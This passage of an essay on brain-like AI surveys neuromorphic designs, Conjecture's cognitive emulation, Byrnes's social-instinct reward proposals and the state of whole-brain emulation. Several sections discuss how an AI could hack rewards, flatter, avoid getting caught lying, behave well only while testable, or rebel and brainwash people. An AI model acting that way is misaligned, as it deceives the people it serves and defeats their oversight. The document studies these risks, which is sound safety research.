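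Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that a naive copy of our neural architecture would reproduce our weaknesses along with our strengths. They argue that even a copy of someone like Gandhi might not be safe, since it could get physical details wrong or have different experiences from the original. They prefer to isolate beneficial properties and leave the rest. They also prefer work that improves safety without drastically increasing capability, and warn that some attempts to replicate neural systems could increase the risks.

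Engineers who copy only part of the brain have to know what to leave out. The same roadmap concedes that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain are critical for safety, and that a team working only with abstract tasks or algorithms may miss crucial details, so it recommends working at all of Marr's levels together. This is a sensible research plan, but the reason for it supports much of Bostrom's worry. Engineers can keep the brain's safeguards and discard its vices only if they can tell them apart, and neuromorphic AI may arrive before they can. Bostrom could welcome a well-understood brain mechanism, and the roadmap doesn't defend putting poorly understood ones into a powerful agent, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the understanding will come soon enough.

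Some later proposals look riskier by the roadmap's standard. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* recommends adding three features of the mammalian brain to large AI models: the ability to act, a hierarchical structure in which parts combine into wholes, and episodic memory (memory for particular events). These are meant to make the models safer, easier to interpret and more human-like. A clearer internal structure could well help with interpretation, but a system that acts in the world and remembers what happened to it is also a more capable agent. "Scientist AI", a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* discusses, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would direct growing capability toward explanation and prediction, and away from open-ended action, to reduce the danger of deception and power-seeking. Both designs might turn out to be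 safe, but we can't assume that a feature will make AI safer just because brains have it.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who also worked on the 2024 roadmap, offers domestication as a model in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). Social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and humans have harnessed those instincts. Zador suggests that they could inspire ways of aligning AI. Domestication shows that one species can use another's social instincts for its own purposes. But the animals were much less intelligent than their breeders, who had many generations to remove aggressive ones. A badly bred dog also did limited harm, and breeders could try again.

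### Whether a brain-like AI would fail in familiar ways

Another possible advantage of a brain-like AI is that people would know roughly what to expect from it. Mineault and colleagues mention the prospect of "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". Minai similarly wants people to hold an AGI to no higher a standard than well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Societies have ways of dealing with minds that roughly meet this standard, including courts, references, probation periods and folk wisdom.

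How much of that would carry over depends on what the engineers copied. In a note to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed a human-like profile of strengths and weaknesses as an advantage of emulation that neuromorphic AI may lack. A system with a human-like cortex and an alien reward function might learn and forget somewhat as people do, which would help its makers forecast its abilities at each stage. They would know much less about its goals. Knowing how jealous people behave would not help them predict a mind that has never been jealous, and such knowledge could do harm if the system's ordinary manner persuaded people to trust it as they would a colleague.

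*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from Conjecture, an AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, proposed emulating human thinking at the level of its logic, without simulating neurons. An AI that was good at chess, for example, would be good at it for the same reasons that a person is. Any step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided that the output was what a human mind would logically produce and that nothing unexplained was going on in the background.

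Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, which in its view includes most modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and record where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers use the word "unsafe" to mark code that lacks the usual protections. It hoped that this understanding would let developers hold a system to roughly human abilities and know when it was about to exceed them. When in doubt, the system would fall back on human-like mistakes. As a test, replacing the people in any scheme that relies on them with these systems should not drastically change how the scheme works.

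Despite its name, cognitive emulation copies no mechanism from the brain, so it is neither neuromorphic AI nor whole-brain emulation. As Conjecture explained, a whole-brain emulation remains a black box, and people who trust it are trusting the process that made it, whereas a cognitive emulation was supposed to be understandable in itself. Such a system would reason very much like a human and, if the plan worked, be much less messy than a brain. Eth's single axis can't represent that combination.

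Conjecture's proposal also treated human values very differently than Bostrom and Eth did. They worried about a mind with human intelligence and no compassion, while Conjecture expected to factor out emotions, values and desires "to a large extent", so that users could direct the system to many kinds of task. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a powerful agent acting on its own needs good values, but a limited tool under a careful user's control might be safer with no strong wants. Still, human institutions are safe partly because employees sometimes refuse to do terrible things. A workforce without values would pass Conjecture's replacement test only until somebody gave it an order that people would have refused. Conjecture accepted that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster, and said it was not offering a solution to misuse.

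Conjecture claimed that people have a lot of experience building beneficial and safe systems within the range of human abilities. One commenter replied that the lack of this knowledge is a major reason for the present danger, citing companies that race each other to build AI. Conjecture also withheld most technical details to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders could not check whether the design was feasible. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objected that they would have to take its safety at face value, just as they do with black-box models. It also warned that the mere existence of a new architecture would probably lead others to replicate it without the same caution. Selective copying from the brain has the same problem, since a competitor can copy the useful mechanism without the safeguard.

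Conjecture also admitted that its path to AGI was slower. It pointed to chess programs, where AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is stronger and in a sense simpler than Deep Blue, which required a lot of custom work by people. That precedent is discouraging for a plan to build intelligence from components people understand.

Conjecture later presented the idea more modestly. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI component by component, training language models for specific and predictable tasks, using them sparingly, and automating real workflows before attempting harder ones. Longterm Wiki lists a further roadmap from December 2024, by which time the company was writing about "Cognitive Software". In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent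 AI. Companies close for many reasons, so the closure doesn't refute the idea. But nobody has yet shown that engineers can assemble a general intelligence out of parts they understand, and the first-principles de novo AI that Bostrom preferred would require much the same.

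## Can human social instincts be built into a machine, and would they be enough?

Whether a partial copy of the brain would lack compassion depends on where compassion comes from. If it comes with intelligence, neuromorphic AI might be kinder than Bostrom feared. If it depends on separate brain mechanisms, engineers could leave those out and still get the intelligence they wanted. Steven Byrnes thinks the mechanisms are separate and is trying to work out how to build them.

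### Byrnes's two subsystems

In the post *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part has to learn its job from scratch. The part that does, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes supply its learning rules and general layout, but its billions or trillions of adjustable connections start with random values. Its early outputs are useless to the animal (they might make it twitch) and improve only with experience.

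The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from evolved instructions in the genome, such as which muscles to contract when vomiting. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird. Byrnes argues that the visual cortex couldn't do this job because it learns its own categories, so the genome can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. He thinks this is why the brain has a second visual system, in the brainstem, which some writers have considered redundant.

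The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem, largely by sending it reward signals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms, but the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

Byrnes's account resembles the old theory of a "lizard brain" with a rational human layer on top, which he agrees is rubbish. In his version neither part is newer, and he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both.

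### How a drive becomes a want

Innate drives are much cruder than the things people consciously want, such as paying off a mortgage, so Byrnes has to explain how the drives lead to such wants. He describes the brain as running a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. A learned model of the world predicts the results of actions the animal might take, an "actor" proposes plans, and a "critic" estimates how much reward each plan will bring.

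The critic does most of the work of turning drives into wants. In the textbook version, it learns by the rule

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),  V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the reward the critic predicts from situation s, r is the reward that actually arrives, and s′ is the next situation. γ makes later rewards count slightly less, α sets the learning speed, and δ is the prediction error.

For example, a child who has never eaten cake starts with a V(cake) of 0. When the child eats a slice, the Steering Subsystem detects sugar and sends a reward of 1. If α is 0.5, V(cake) rises to 0.5, and a second slice raises it to 0.75. The bakery also gains value, because it leads to a situation with a high V. Eventually the thought of walking to the bakery scores well, and the child starts planning trips there. The Steering Subsystem has responded only to sugar throughout and still has no concept of a bakery.

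The brain's real algorithm is more complicated and not fully understood, but if it is of this general kind, every want ultimately depends on the reward r. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its programmers set the reward permanently to zero, it will make random moves forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice". Byrnes also cites neuroscientists' findings that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus orchestrate aggression, and that others orchestrate parenting and sociability. He expects the same of people, which seems a reasonable guess, though human morality involves much more than rodent parenting does.

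### What an engineer would copy

Byrnes sorts the drives that a Steering Subsystem could contain into three groups. Some may be necessary for general intelligence, such as curiosity or a tendency to pay attention to human speech. Others are part of human nature but not necessary for intelligence, such as compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger and the fear of spiders. The rest are drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

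Byrnes's main evidence that compassion is optional comes from high-functioning sociopaths. They understand language, science and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans. They can also say correctly what honour or justice requires, but they don't care about it. An AI that could do everything such a person can do would count as AGI. This is strong evidence that an adult can be intelligent without ordinary compassion, but weaker evidence that a mind could develop with no social drives at all. As Byrnes acknowledges, sociopaths do have some social drives, such as a greater interest in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

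A developer who wants a powerful AI quickly would therefore copy the learning machinery, add curiosity and anything else that proved necessary, and write a reward function for the job at hand. The resulting system would plan capably and pursue whatever its developer rewarded. For example, rewarding a rising bank balance would work until the system became competent enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank.

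Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex to build AI, has argued that this kind of work is safe because a cortex has no goals. In Byrnes's paraphrase, a cortex is like a map sitting on a table. Byrnes agrees but replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Whoever finishes the project will attach some source of motivation, and Hawkins says little about how to design that source.

The Steering Subsystem is also harder to copy than the cortex. In the discussion beneath *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes described the cortex as running one big, fairly uniform learning algorithm, so what researchers learn from a small patch may apply to most of it. The Steering Subsystem has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Neuroscientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would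 take 300 years at the present rate. Engineers would not need all of them, and the pace could increase (Byrnes wants mapping them to be a research priority), but nobody yet knows exactly which groups produce compassion. Byrnes, meanwhile, tentatively forecasts that superintelligent brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away.

### Whether the cortex really starts out blank

Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. By Byrnes's account, his supporters include computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly, and probably Hawkins. His opponents include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built specialised mental modules into the brain, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Others propose "evolutionary pretraining", in which the cortex starts life with useful abilities, as a language model does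 when a company adapts it to a new task. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that sides with learning, notes that the two views lead to different expectations about how AGI would differ from people, and so about how to make it safe.

If opponents of the blank-cortex view are right, a close copy of the cortex might bring some human social knowledge with it. That would be only mildly reassuring, because a team that copied only the cortex's learning rule would not get whatever evolution had stored in the connections, and a machine could know about people without caring about them. The example of sociopaths also holds whether or not the cortex starts out blank.

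The dispute matters more for Byrnes's remedy than for his warning. If part of human kindness depends on content that evolution built into the cortex, engineers could copy every relevant circuit in the hypothalamus and still fail to reproduce that kindness.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

A nonhuman motive isn't necessarily dangerous, and *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* says that a further argument is needed to show that it is. Byrnes gives a version of that argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue from February 2026 (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Suppose an AI can found a company and run it successfully for years. It can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice: the AI is imitating people who know how to do such things, or it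 wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that would produce them.

A search of that kind does not protect anything the objective leaves out. Byrnes says it turns "it's good if the human is happy" into an attempt to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". People who built reinforcement-learning systems in the 2010s constantly saw small versions of this as reward hacking. Humans also pursue outcomes, but Byrnes says evolution gave us social instincts that make us less ruthless than we would otherwise be.

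He thinks today's language models are not ruthless by default, because they learned mainly by imitating people who aren't. But he expects imitation to stop improving these systems well short of superintelligence, and he thinks further progress would require the dangerous kind of search, which might come from a new design or from changes to language models.

Several commenters disputed this. One pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing part of how companies train language models. Another suggested that a model with a good character could keep learning without losing it, because it would interpret new experience through the values it already had, as people often do. Byrnes replied that a system inventing whole new fields needs some ground truth to stop its errors from compounding. He expects this ground truth to amount to an objective and, over a long enough time, to dilute the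 niceness the system acquired from people.

Nobody has run the test Byrnes has in mind, which is to seal millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and see whether they build new sciences from nothing. Better language models don't refute his prediction that AIs will be ruthless, because he predicts the same of language models if their power comes from pursuing outcomes. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents only partly fit this prediction, because the models changed what they did when the evidence of real harm was clear enough.

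### Choosing the motives

Byrnes sees two broad ways to do better than a bank-balance reward. Developers could choose a specific goal for the AI, such as helping its supervisor or designing a solar cell without side effects, and build the system to pursue it. He calls this "controlled AGI". Or they could work out how human social instincts operate, remove the worst of them and build the rest into the AI. People would not know the specific goals of such a "social-instinct AGI" in advance. They would trust it because they understood the process that produced those goals, much as parents trust grown-up children whose plans they can't predict.

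He originally recommended work on both, partly because developers could combine them. Humans prove that social instincts can produce decent behaviour at least sometimes, but there is no similar proof in nature for controlled AGI. By July 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about control. Rewarding an AI for pleasing people in the moment encourages flattery, and rewarding it for pleasing them in the long run gives it a reason to take over and brainwash them.

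One commenter on Byrnes's July notes defended a different designed motive, risk aversion, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that strongly preferred a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on ruling the world would have little reason to rebel, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied with a toy case in which people need the AI's advice on stopping another, hostile AI. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Honest advice is unwelcome, so people follow it only some of the time, and when they don't, the hostile AI destroys everyone, including the adviser. Flattering advice always earns the payment, but the hostile AI still wins. Honest advice is worse for the AI than rebellion unless people follow it more than half the time. Making the AI care more about its guaranteed payment makes flattery more attractive as well as obedience. The objection is a good one where people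 cannot check the advice, but it has much less force for work they can check.

### The 2017 case for social drives

The optimistic case for social drives is older than Byrnes's series. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly (who also supports a blank cortex) argued that people can and should reason about a neuromorphic AI by analogy with humans, although doing so would be a mistake with other kinds of AI. They proposed that basic drives promoting social interaction may be essential for a mind to develop its cognitive abilities, and could also be a focus for making it friendly.

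If social drives are essential for intelligence, nobody could build the ruthless planner by leaving them out. Byrnes's sociopaths count against the strong version of that premise. A weaker version fits his list of things an AGI might need, which includes a drive to attend to human faces and speech. But an AGI could have that drive without being good to people, because attention can also serve harmful ends.

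According to a summary of the paper posted on Hugging Face, Jilk and colleagues also suggested rewards that satiate, as hunger does after a meal, so that an AI would not go on making paperclips forever. This would help limit the AI's greed but would not make it fully safe. An AI whose reward stops growing at 100 paperclips can still increase its expected reward by raising its chance of keeping them from 99% to 99.9%, and people who might take them away are an obvious risk. To be safe, a satiable drive also has to stay satisfied without much effort.

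They also wanted the AI to have a good upbringing, but the drives had to be in place first. Byrnes notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and that such stories often end with somebody losing a limb. He thinks a family upbringing would probably work for an AI that had the right instincts, but he doubts that it is necessary. He also warns that its effects could fade, because a brain-like AI would keep learning afterwards, as grown children do when they move to a distant city and drop their parents' habits.

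### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, gives his most detailed attempt at a design. He imagines that somebody has already worked out how the cortex produces intelligence, that rival groups are at most a year or two behind, and that the programmers have asked him what reward function to write. He starts from four human drives:

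- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward applies when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want others to like them, and it grows into pride and a self-image.
- Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant.
- Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights with enemies.

He would leave out the last two. In his model, the brain tags each person as friend or enemy, and the same circuit produces kindness or spite depending on the tag, so programmers could fix the tag at "friend". He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough reason for such an AI to stand up to bullies. But it might have trouble understanding spiteful people if it understands others by briefly simulating their feelings.

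The remaining two drives are hard to install because a reward function has no direct access to what the system understands. The Steering Subsystem can detect sugar, but it cannot detect that a friend has just lost her job. Programmers would have to find the system's concepts of human emotions, label them so that the reward code could recognise them, get the system to use them whenever it thought about a person, and make the resulting thoughts trigger reward. Byrnes leans towards finding the concepts with interpretability tools after the AI has watched a great deal of video. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier post in his series, reports good progress on reverse-engineering the human version, with "tons more work to do". His proposed circuit is still a hypothesis, which he derived from principles of neuroscience and algorithms before working out how it would explain everyday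 behaviour.

He wants the machine to have both sympathy and a desire for approval because he thinks either drive would be dangerous alone. Sympathy alone would produce a machine that maximised pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip. The desire for approval counters this, because a system that is proud of being honest and respectful would not want to treat people that way. But a machine that sought only approval could end up rewiring people to adore it.

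So the balance matters, and Byrnes argues that a good one exists. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward overrides everything else and an extremely weak one does nothing, so there should be settings in between where it does some good without taking over. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and doesn't say where those settings are.

There is a further difficulty, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the system scores each plan as

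w × (pleasure given to people) + (pride in carrying the plan out)

where w is the strength of Sympathy Reward. Ordinary help gives people 10 units of pleasure and the system 5 units of pride. Drugging everyone gives 100 units of pleasure and costs 50 units of pride. The system prefers ordinary help as long as w is below about 0.61. Then it invents a better drug, worth 1,000 units of pleasure, and the limit falls to about 0.06. A setting of 0.3 was safe before the invention and is disastrous after it. Byrnes's best answer is that a proud and far-sighted system would see where its research was leading and stop. That might work, but only if its pride concerned the whole course of its life and not just the next action.

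### An AI that takes pride in telling the truth

What the system is proud of therefore matters a great deal, and Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something. Someone might become a proud wine expert because the people they admire love wine, or because they love wine themselves and come to admire others who do. He prefers to rely on the second process because an AI seeking a particular person's admiration would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. Seeming honest is easier to learn because it immediately affects how people react.

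His favourite plan is to build an AI that hates being confused, so comes to take pride in honesty and clear thinking, and insists on telling people what it has worked out. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would read everything, think about how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence, and explain the options. He acknowledges that it resembles him, that he has only a vague idea of how the pride would develop, and that people might ignore its advice. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail," but the alternatives he can think of seem worse to him.

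This is far from a testable design, but it is useful for showing how specific the engineering has to be. "Give it human values" doesn't specify which drives to include, how strong they should be, whom they should cover or what the system should be proud of, and seemingly small mistakes in any of these could produce something horrible.

### Human nature as a template

Herd no longer thinks the approach he helped to propose in 2017 is adequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI. He thinks such a system probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, he argues, humans behave well largely because of the society around them, and an AGI would not be in that position.

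If Byrnes or somebody else succeeded, the first reason could disappear, but the second would remain. Herd doesn't think that psychopaths or false beliefs alone explain genocide and slavery. Ordinary people with normal instincts took part because they were also self-interested, because they persuaded themselves that the victims had started it or weren't really human, and because refusing could have put their families at risk. One reply suggested that an AI might do better, since a language model has no peer group to fear. That removes one cause of atrocities, but it also means the AI has no friends or neighbours to talk it out of taking part.

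Some human vices, such as spite in Byrnes's account, look easy to leave out in theory. Group loyalty is harder to leave out, because sympathy needs some rule about whom it covers. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, voices and ways of moving. The detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but culture and motive affect how they respond to anything in between. People can stop sympathizing with someone whose suffering is unpleasant to think about. An AI with the same mechanism might stop caring about us, or might care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans only and let animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. The programmers would be making that choice on behalf of everyone else.

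Status-seeking is even harder to remove, because it comes from the same Approval Reward that is supposed to produce honesty and respect for norms. Engineers can't remove one and keep the other without understanding how experience turns a liking for approval into vanity in some people and integrity in others, so Byrnes plans to study human personality differences. Intelligence doesn't seem to determine which trait develops. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all accounts decent, with the physicist William Shockley, who was brilliant but, in Byrnes's view, not at all decent.

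Even a perfect set of drives would be operating in conditions unlike those that shaped human instincts, which developed for beings with bodies who grow up slowly among others of about the same ability. A machine could think many times faster, rewrite its own code and have far more virtual neurons than would fit in a skull. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, lists "motivation drift" and "representation drift" among the ways an agent's goals can change. Broadly, its drives can shift, or its concepts can shift so that the same drive points at something new. Byrnes sees a dilemma for programmers. If they keep correcting the system's sense of good and bad, it will eventually exploit flaws in the corrections, but if they stop, new ideas will gradually change what the old lessons mean. Human societies face the same dilemma, but their members have different flaws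 and can restrain one another, while a million copies of one AI would all have the same flaw.

Byrnes expects competition to create pressure to replace generous AIs with selfish ones, and a developer who regards compassion as a handicap can leave it out. He also says that nearly everyone now working towards brain-like AI dismisses the risk of extinction.

### What power does to people

An AGI much more capable than the people around it would have great power over them, so it matters whether human decency survives power. In his notes, Byrnes argues both sides through an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they can imagine getting caught, and a superintelligence could make plans in which that was practically impossible. The optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon hero, even though neither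 could catch them. Byrnes offers little data beyond the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which participants led groups in games played for real money. Leaders could enrich themselves in a way that shrank the group's total earnings. They did so more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more freedom in what they could choose. Honest participants behaved better at first, but over time their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

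Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that power went with more selfish behaviour among people who saw being moral as a minor part of who they were, but with less among people who saw it as a major part. This result is more encouraging for Byrnes's plan, which depends on pride in one's own character. He concludes that some such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only in "a certain kind of setup".

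These experiments are weak evidence because the stakes were small and the participants knew that researchers were watching. Psychology also has a poor record of replication. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) called for a systematic effort to identify and replicate the key findings about human values before anyone relies on them to design AI.

The historical evidence involves real stakes, but the people who gained absolute power were hardly a random sample, since ruthless people are probably better at getting it. A commenter on Byrnes's February dialogue observed that even the most powerful rulers had to worry about losing power and about dying. The commenter found this hopeful, because someone with a perfectly secure position and a superintelligence to do the work could help everyone while giving up almost nothing, and so would need only slightly more kindness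 than cruelty. This argument may hold for cruelty that comes from fear, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who is sincerely wrong about what is good for people and no longer needs anyone's permission.

A machine with human drives might be in that position. Its makers could not safely find out beforehand how it would behave, because they could still switch it off during testing, and a clever machine might know that.

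## What whole-brain emulation requires and how far it has got

Copying a whole brain takes less understanding than building compassion into a machine, but it takes far more data, which has to come from two different kinds of work. One is scanning a particular brain to find out which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The other is learning the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience. The scan captures most of what makes one person different from another, so a team would have to repeat it for everyone it copied. The rules are probably much the same in all of us, although genes, hormones and drugs affect them, so researchers would have to do most of that work only once.

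### From a brain to a map

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Researchers today map brain tissue largely by the procedure that Bostrom proposed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that laboratories preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image the slices with electron microscopes. Each pixel has to cover only about 10 nanometres, or the thinnest branches of neighbouring neurons blur together in the image. A typical human brain cut into 30-nanometre slices would yield more than five million of them. The process destroys the brain, so a team could not go back for anything important it had failed to record, which is a good reason to practise on mice.

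Imaging is slow. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one estimate that imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging its details enough for an ordinary light microscope to see. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, which is worse. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects data about 56 times as fast, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. Nobody has yet built an instrument that combines its speed with the first team's resolution, but one would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM costs $175,000 to $250,000, so enough similar instruments to finish in one year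 would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, before staff, chemicals and storage.

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry, whereas researchers can stain expanded tissue to reveal particular proteins, including the receptors that help determine what a connection does. Each extra round of staining and imaging adds time.

Software then has to trace each neuron through the images. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct these errors. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed while treating epilepsy. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of data. Correcting a neuron took experts over 3.5 hours, and the original release included only 104 fully corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion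 neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

Better software is changing this quickly. Max Schons led the 2025 report that Zanichelli also worked on. His more personal roadmap, *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes PATHFINDER, a Google system that learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. He says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a human brain, nearly 4 billion hours of work would remain, enough to occupy about two million people full time for a year. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is trying to make tracing easier by getting each neuron to produce its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a colour code. This requires delivering genes into living brain tissue, so it suits mice much better than people.

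Schons estimates that, at today's prices, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. He expects the first mouse connectome to cost hundreds of millions. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, and that would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost about $1 billion.

### How much detail is enough?

These figures mean little unless the scan records the details an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven increasingly fine levels of detail at which a computer might model a brain.

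| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as modules of a program |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire, and the changing state of their synapses (the junctions between neurons) |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each neuron's membrane |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
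| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8 | How proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | The behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Emulation is practical only if details below some level don't matter, just as a programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the electrons in its chips. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though a couple thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Even within that range, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that level 5 would take about ten thousand times as much computing power as level 4. A model could use more detail in some parts of the brain than in others.

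Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the necessary level of detail as a central unsolved question. Their minimum for calling something an emulation is close to level 4. They think researchers can find out how much more detail is needed only by building models of small animals and seeing what goes wrong.

### Why the wiring does not settle the behaviour

A fruit-fly model from 2024 shows what a connectome leaves open. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of a female fly's brain and gave every neuron the same simple rule. Slightly simplified, it is

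τ · dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + W · Σ_j s_j · n_ij · a_j(t)

V_i is the voltage of neuron i, which decays towards a resting value V_rest at a speed set by τ. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The sum is the total signal arriving from every other neuron j. In it, a_j is how much neuron j has been firing, n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of a single synapse.

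The connectome supplies n_ij directly but doesn't establish any other parameter with certainty. Shiu's team inferred s_j from predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases and took τ from earlier experiments. They then adjusted W, a single number for the whole brain, until a feeding neuron responded realistically to sugar.

The same wiring diagram can produce different behaviour, depending on which synapses excite and which inhibit. Suppose a neuron receives 10 synapses from neuron A and 8 from neuron B, each with strength W, and A and B fire equally. If both excite it, the total input is 18W. If B inhibits it, the total is only 2W, and the neuron may stay silent.

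Experiments on the worm *C. elegans* support this worry. Researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed accounts for neuropeptides, an important group of these chemicals.

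Recordings of activity in a living brain can supply many of a model's missing parameters, but different sets of parameters sometimes produce much the same activity. A model with the wrong parameters can therefore match the recordings, yet may fail in situations they didn't cover. Switching neurons on and off helps to rule out such models.

Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record all 86 billion individually. To build a human emulation, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape and chemistry after death, using relationships worked out in animals. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. A complete human connectome could therefore exist for years before anyone knew how to run it.

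### Models that cannot learn

The fly equation covers only fast signalling. Over a few thousandths of a second this may be a fair approximation, but real synapses don't stay the same. They strengthen and weaken briefly within seconds, change more lastingly over minutes and hours, and appear or disappear over days. To include this, a model needs a further rule for the strength w_ij of each connection, something like

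w_ij(t+1) = w_ij(t) + F(firing of i and j, chemical signals, …)

A frozen emulation sets F to zero, so it could perhaps finish a sentence sensibly but would never remember having said it.

Finding F is much harder than finding the wiring. Both electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so each brain provides a single snapshot, which doesn't show how its synapses reached their current state. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial plasticity datasets for the larval zebrafish, which is otherwise one of the best animals for this work. A slightly wrong rule could gradually change an emulated person's values as well as their memories.

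A team led from Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and combined the wiring with other evidence about how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. This is encouraging, but the circuit is specialised and does a much simpler job than learning whom to trust.

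According to Schons, any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones and other chemical systems, and some cells that aren't neurons. The 2025 report's formal minimum omits plasticity. A claim to have emulated a brain could therefore mean very different things, depending on which list of requirements the developers used.

### Worms

The worm C. elegans has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, so critics of emulation reasonably ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011 and can simulate basic crawling. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the simulated body but not back again, so the simulated worm cannot respond to what it touches.

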